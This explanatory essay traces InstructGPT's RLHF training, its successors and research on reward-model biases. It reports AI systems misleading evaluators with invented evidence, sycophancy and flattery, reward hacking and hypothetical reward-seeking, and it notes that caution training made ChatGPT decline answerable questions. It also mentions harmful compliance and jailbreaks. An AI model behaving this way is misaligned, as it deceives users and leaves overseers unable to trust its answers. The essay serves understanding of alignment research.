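Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts that illustrate failures of the 175B InstructGPT model, but did not select among its answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories, attributing some to experts, before noting that there was no hard scientific evidence for them. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained too few prompts with false premises.

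Another prompt was about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved and only at the end mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. GPT-3's answer was worse, claiming that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Ouyang and colleagues trace InstructGPT's hedging partly to their own instructions, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about uncertainty. Labelers may have favored hedged answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned that preference.

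InstructGPT also struggled with prompts that set several constraints at once, such as a request for ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France, and with limits on the number of sentences. It often answered in English when the prompt was in another language. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote one, though mostly in English, whereas GPT-3 produced more writing exercises. Ouyang and colleagues saw such cases as a promising sign that instruction-following carries over to languages that were rare in the training data.

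The InstructGPT paper describes obedience to harmful requests as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed more questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice that included bribing or threatening an employee. This is expected, because training put helpfulness first. A dangerous answer could therefore get a high preference score during training.

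### Is human preference a good measure?

Long answers, like hedging, can become more common because raters like them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human rankings, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

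Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were OpenAI models simulating humans, and such judges may favor long answers. But length alone cannot explain the result, because picking the longest of eight supervised answers gave longer text and a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptively. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish win rates for answers of equal length, so it's unclear how much of InstructGPT's lead came from this effect.

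Reward models can exaggerate the preferences of the people they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Correcting such a bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers instead preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

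A more serious problem arises when raters cannot tell whether an answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and the researchers knew which outputs were correct. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 41.0%, when the model was trained with a reward model specific to that task. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

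The time limits made these tasks hard, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgement, given to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Still, Wen and colleagues used standard methods and did not train the models to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern after RLHF. Over 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common on a test about selling products.

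Raters can also mark down an assistant for disagreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and one told to agree 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. However, they never saw the test on which it was more accurate, and questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics have no agreed correct answer, so the ratings may reflect its manner more than its accuracy.

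More agreement doesn't always earn higher ratings, either. In the same study, the flattering versions scored no higher than the default. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers got 9% higher quality ratings, but *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested more levels of support and found that rated quality rose with mild support and fell once support became flattery.

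There is a good case that preference measured something useful in 2022. Most customers wanted stories, advertisements or ideas, which have no correct answer and which only a reader can judge. GPT-3's main fault was also easy to see, since it takes no expertise or extra time to notice that a model has responded to a request with four more requests. Labelers' answers to narrower questions also support the overall preference. They judged that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, kept to explicit constraints and wrote something suitable for a customer assistant. Wen and colleagues' results are a stronger objection to using preference on difficult technical work, where a wrong answer can look right.

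Style can also be part of an answer's usefulness. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully. Answers with more bold text, greater length or a more varied vocabulary won more often, but each effect was modest. A typical difference in bold text would shift an even contest to about 53 to 47. Adjusting for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking did not clearly match outside tests of capability better than the raw one. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case correcting for length removes real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings side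 by side.

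## How did InstructGPT lead to ChatGPT, and what became of its method?

OpenAI offered its January 2021 instruction model only as a beta. On January 27, 2022, it made InstructGPT models the API's default, which it said was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. Ouyang and colleagues released their paper on March 4. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that OpenAI released a new API model, text-davinci-003, on the Monday of the last week of November and ChatGPT later that week.

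### The models that customers used

| Model | Available from | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 28, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Reward model and PPO |
| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, on dialogue; then reward models and PPO |

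GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's name for an updated series of GPT-3 models. The paper's PPO-ptx models are missing from the table because OpenAI trained its default API models with a different method, FeedME. FeedME was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

Suppose labelers rate four answers to a prompt 7, 7, 6 and 2. FeedME trains the model to imitate the two 7s and ignores the others. A reward model also learns that the 6 is better than the 2, and PPO can then make answers like the 2 less likely. FeedME can't use bad answers this way, and it doesn't train the model to improve on answers that already rate a 7.

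Customers had little chance of knowing this. In the main text of its January announcement, OpenAI described RLHF, presented InstructGPT as the result, and wrote that these models were now the API's defaults. In a footnote, it added that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication. OpenAI did not identify the method until that fall, in an index of its models for researchers. By then, some researchers had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, and they had to correct themselves.

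A critic on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of lying for ten months, or at least of being extremely misleading, and challenged others to name anyone who had understood the announcement correctly. Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but thought that the documentation was easy to misread. This user also thought that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the mistake, although some of its researchers had done more.

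The footnote makes the charge of outright lying hard to support. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method without a reward model or PPO in an announcement mainly about RLHF. The two methods may still have produced models that behaved similarly. Leike said the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, FeedME would have copied their behavior. Some researchers also count repeated training on a model's own best answers as a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

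### Turning InstructGPT into a chatbot

ChatGPT's training had the same three stages as InstructGPT's, with conversations as the data. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and mixed it with the new conversations for supervised fine-tuning. To train the reward models, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO, and repeated this process several times.

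John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the idea came from WebGPT, an earlier system that answered questions using a web browser. People wanted to ask follow-up questions, and sometimes the model needed to ask one itself. The chat project then ran alongside OpenAI's main instruction-following work for most of 2022. When GPT-4 finished training in August, its instruction-tuned versions impressed the staff so much that people "forgot about chat for a little while." The chat team later combined the instruction and dialogue data to get the strengths of both.

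Schulman thinks dialogue also made labeling easier, because people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, while completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task for both the model and the labeler. This could plausibly have led to better data, since InstructGPT's labelers needed pages of guidelines and still had to guess what users meant.

The rules for labelers had changed too. InstructGPT's training put helpfulness above harmlessness, but ChatGPT was supposed to turn down some requests. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an interview with four of ChatGPT's makers, Leike said that labelers now had to write a refusal when a user asked for something the model shouldn't do, and that the model shouldn't claim abilities it lacks. ChatGPT's stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" came out of this training. Nobody had put it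 in explicitly, but raters ranked answers containing it highly.

ChatGPT's makers did not think it was much more capable than its predecessors. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, and Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, another of the makers, said ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT. That description fits the later API models, but the InstructGPT models in the paper came from GPT-3.

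OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and expected a modest response. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

### The flaws OpenAI listed at launch

OpenAI's launch post listed ChatGPT's faults, several of which came from how OpenAI had trained it. The model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, which OpenAI considered hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. And in supervised training, the right answer depends on what the model has learned, but the person writing the demonstration relies on their own knowledge. For example, if a trainer writes the date of an obscure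 battle in a demonstration, and the model has never learned that date, the demonstration trains the model to state dates it hasn't learned.

ChatGPT was also wordy and overused certain phrases. OpenAI attributed this to trainers preferring longer answers that look more thorough, and to over-optimization against the reward model, which the KL penalty is meant to limit. OpenAI therefore knew about length bias in ChatGPT months before Singhal and colleagues measured it in open models.

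Other faults had less obvious causes. The model could respond that it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking, even though OpenAI had built a chatbot partly to allow follow-up questions. It also sometimes complied with harmful requests, so OpenAI added a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content.

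OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest worry was made-up facts, but that InstructGPT and similar models were already in use, and limited tests had suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than those models. Few members of the public had used them. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, soon spread online, and OpenAI began adding them to its training data.

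### Did this work make AI safer?

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as progress in alignment research. They argued that working on systems people already use shows researchers which techniques work, and that fine-tuning costs little compared with training a larger model. They conceded that their approach did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

Paul Christiano, a coauthor who had led OpenAI's earlier RLHF work on summaries, defended the research at greater length. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the method's deeper flaws. He argued that building it gave them a reason to care about those flaws, and that more ambitious proposals also need a reward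 learned from a costly overseer. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too hard.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought the conversational format, the easy access and the public's ignorance of earlier progress mattered more, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

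Habryka later cited Bing Chat, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Schulman's account to Patel is better evidence. Schulman thought an outside developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but only by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training it on the edited versions. He thought one round of training on human-written dialogues would not have been enough. So Christiano was probably right that PPO was unnecessary, but Habryka had reason to doubt that ordinary imitation would have worked as well.

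They also tried to estimate the harm. Habryka attributed about $10 billion of extra AI investment to ChatGPT, and guessed that total investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%, and estimated that it might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one or two weeks. The estimate for the ChatGPT release as a whole was one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed up the development of such systems perhaps three to five times as much as typical AI investment, and saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. These figures are mostly judgement, and the effect of a change in how companies compete is especially hard to express in weeks.

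Part of Christiano's defense was that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano named Schulman as someone who would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good." A commenter answered that, if so, the research had not helped safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the argument depends on which is larger. Christiano considered the harm small because safety researchers were a small fraction of the people advancing AI and were not trying to speed it up.

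Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano also expected difficulties, since people struggle to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a system that turned on its overseers might do so too quickly for them to correct it. But researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison, and RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic failures to study. Wen and colleagues' experiment with misled evaluators gives some support to both sides, since it is the kind of study Christiano hoped for and it found the problem that worried critics.

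### What became of the three stages

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) still describes a similar training process, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses and continues with reinforcement learning. But much of the human labor is gone, as existing models now write some of the ideal responses and the rewards come from many sources besides labelers' rankings.

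Some developers dropped the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). InstructGPT's reward model loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that needs only the policy and the starting model:

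loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's gives a difference of 0.1 × 2 log 2, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Developers can therefore train on a fixed set of ranked pairs, without a value network and without generating new answers during training. In a summarization test with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. DPO's weakness is that the pairs are fixed, so nobody ranks the new kinds of answers the policy gives as it changes.

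AI systems took over much of the ranking. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to short written principles, then fine-tuned it on the revisions. They then had a model choose the less harmful of two answers using similar principles, and trained a preference model on these choices for reinforcement learning. People still ranked answers for helpfulness. The principles are easier to read and change than thousands of separate judgements, although a model must still interpret them.

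OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar role. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI generated training examples by giving a reasoning model the relevant safety rules and prompting it to reason about them before answering. A second model, also given the rules, selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the selected examples, so that it learned to recall the rules unaided. Next they used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that had access to the rules. No person wrote any of the reasoning or answers. This method departs furthest from InstructGPT, in which most of the information about good behavior came from labelers' individual choices.

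For mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct answers directly. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero, checking final answers by rule and running code against tests. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the model being trained can learn to exploit one. It also replaced PPO's value network with a simpler comparison, scoring each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. For the finished R1 model, however, DeepSeek went back to demonstrations and used reward models of human preference for general requests, because a program cannot check whether a story is good or advice is kind.

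### Sycophancy and reward-seeking

OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025 because of this remaining dependence on what people like. It updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, on April 25 and began to reverse the change on April 28. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

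OpenAI later gave a fuller explanation, saying that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as writing that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal," which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users had responded well.

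*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT coauthor who had since left OpenAI. Lowe praised the company for publishing these details but considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Such data lacks the safeguards of the 2022 project, whose labelers mostly judged answers to other people's requests, followed written guidelines, and could ask researchers about doubtful cases. A ChatGPT user rates an answer about their own idea or quarrel, with no instructions to reward accuracy. Labelers have biases too, but they have less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else.

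OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and noted that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Giving users more choice may help with tone, but it doesn't remove the incentive to tell each user what they want to hear.

GPT-4o may simply have picked up a manner that earned high ratings. A more capable model could instead turn to reward-seeking, working out what its grader rewards and aiming for that even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect in ordinary use, because the grader often rewards the same answer the user wants. A test would need cases where the two differ. For example, researchers could teach a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then check which it pursues.
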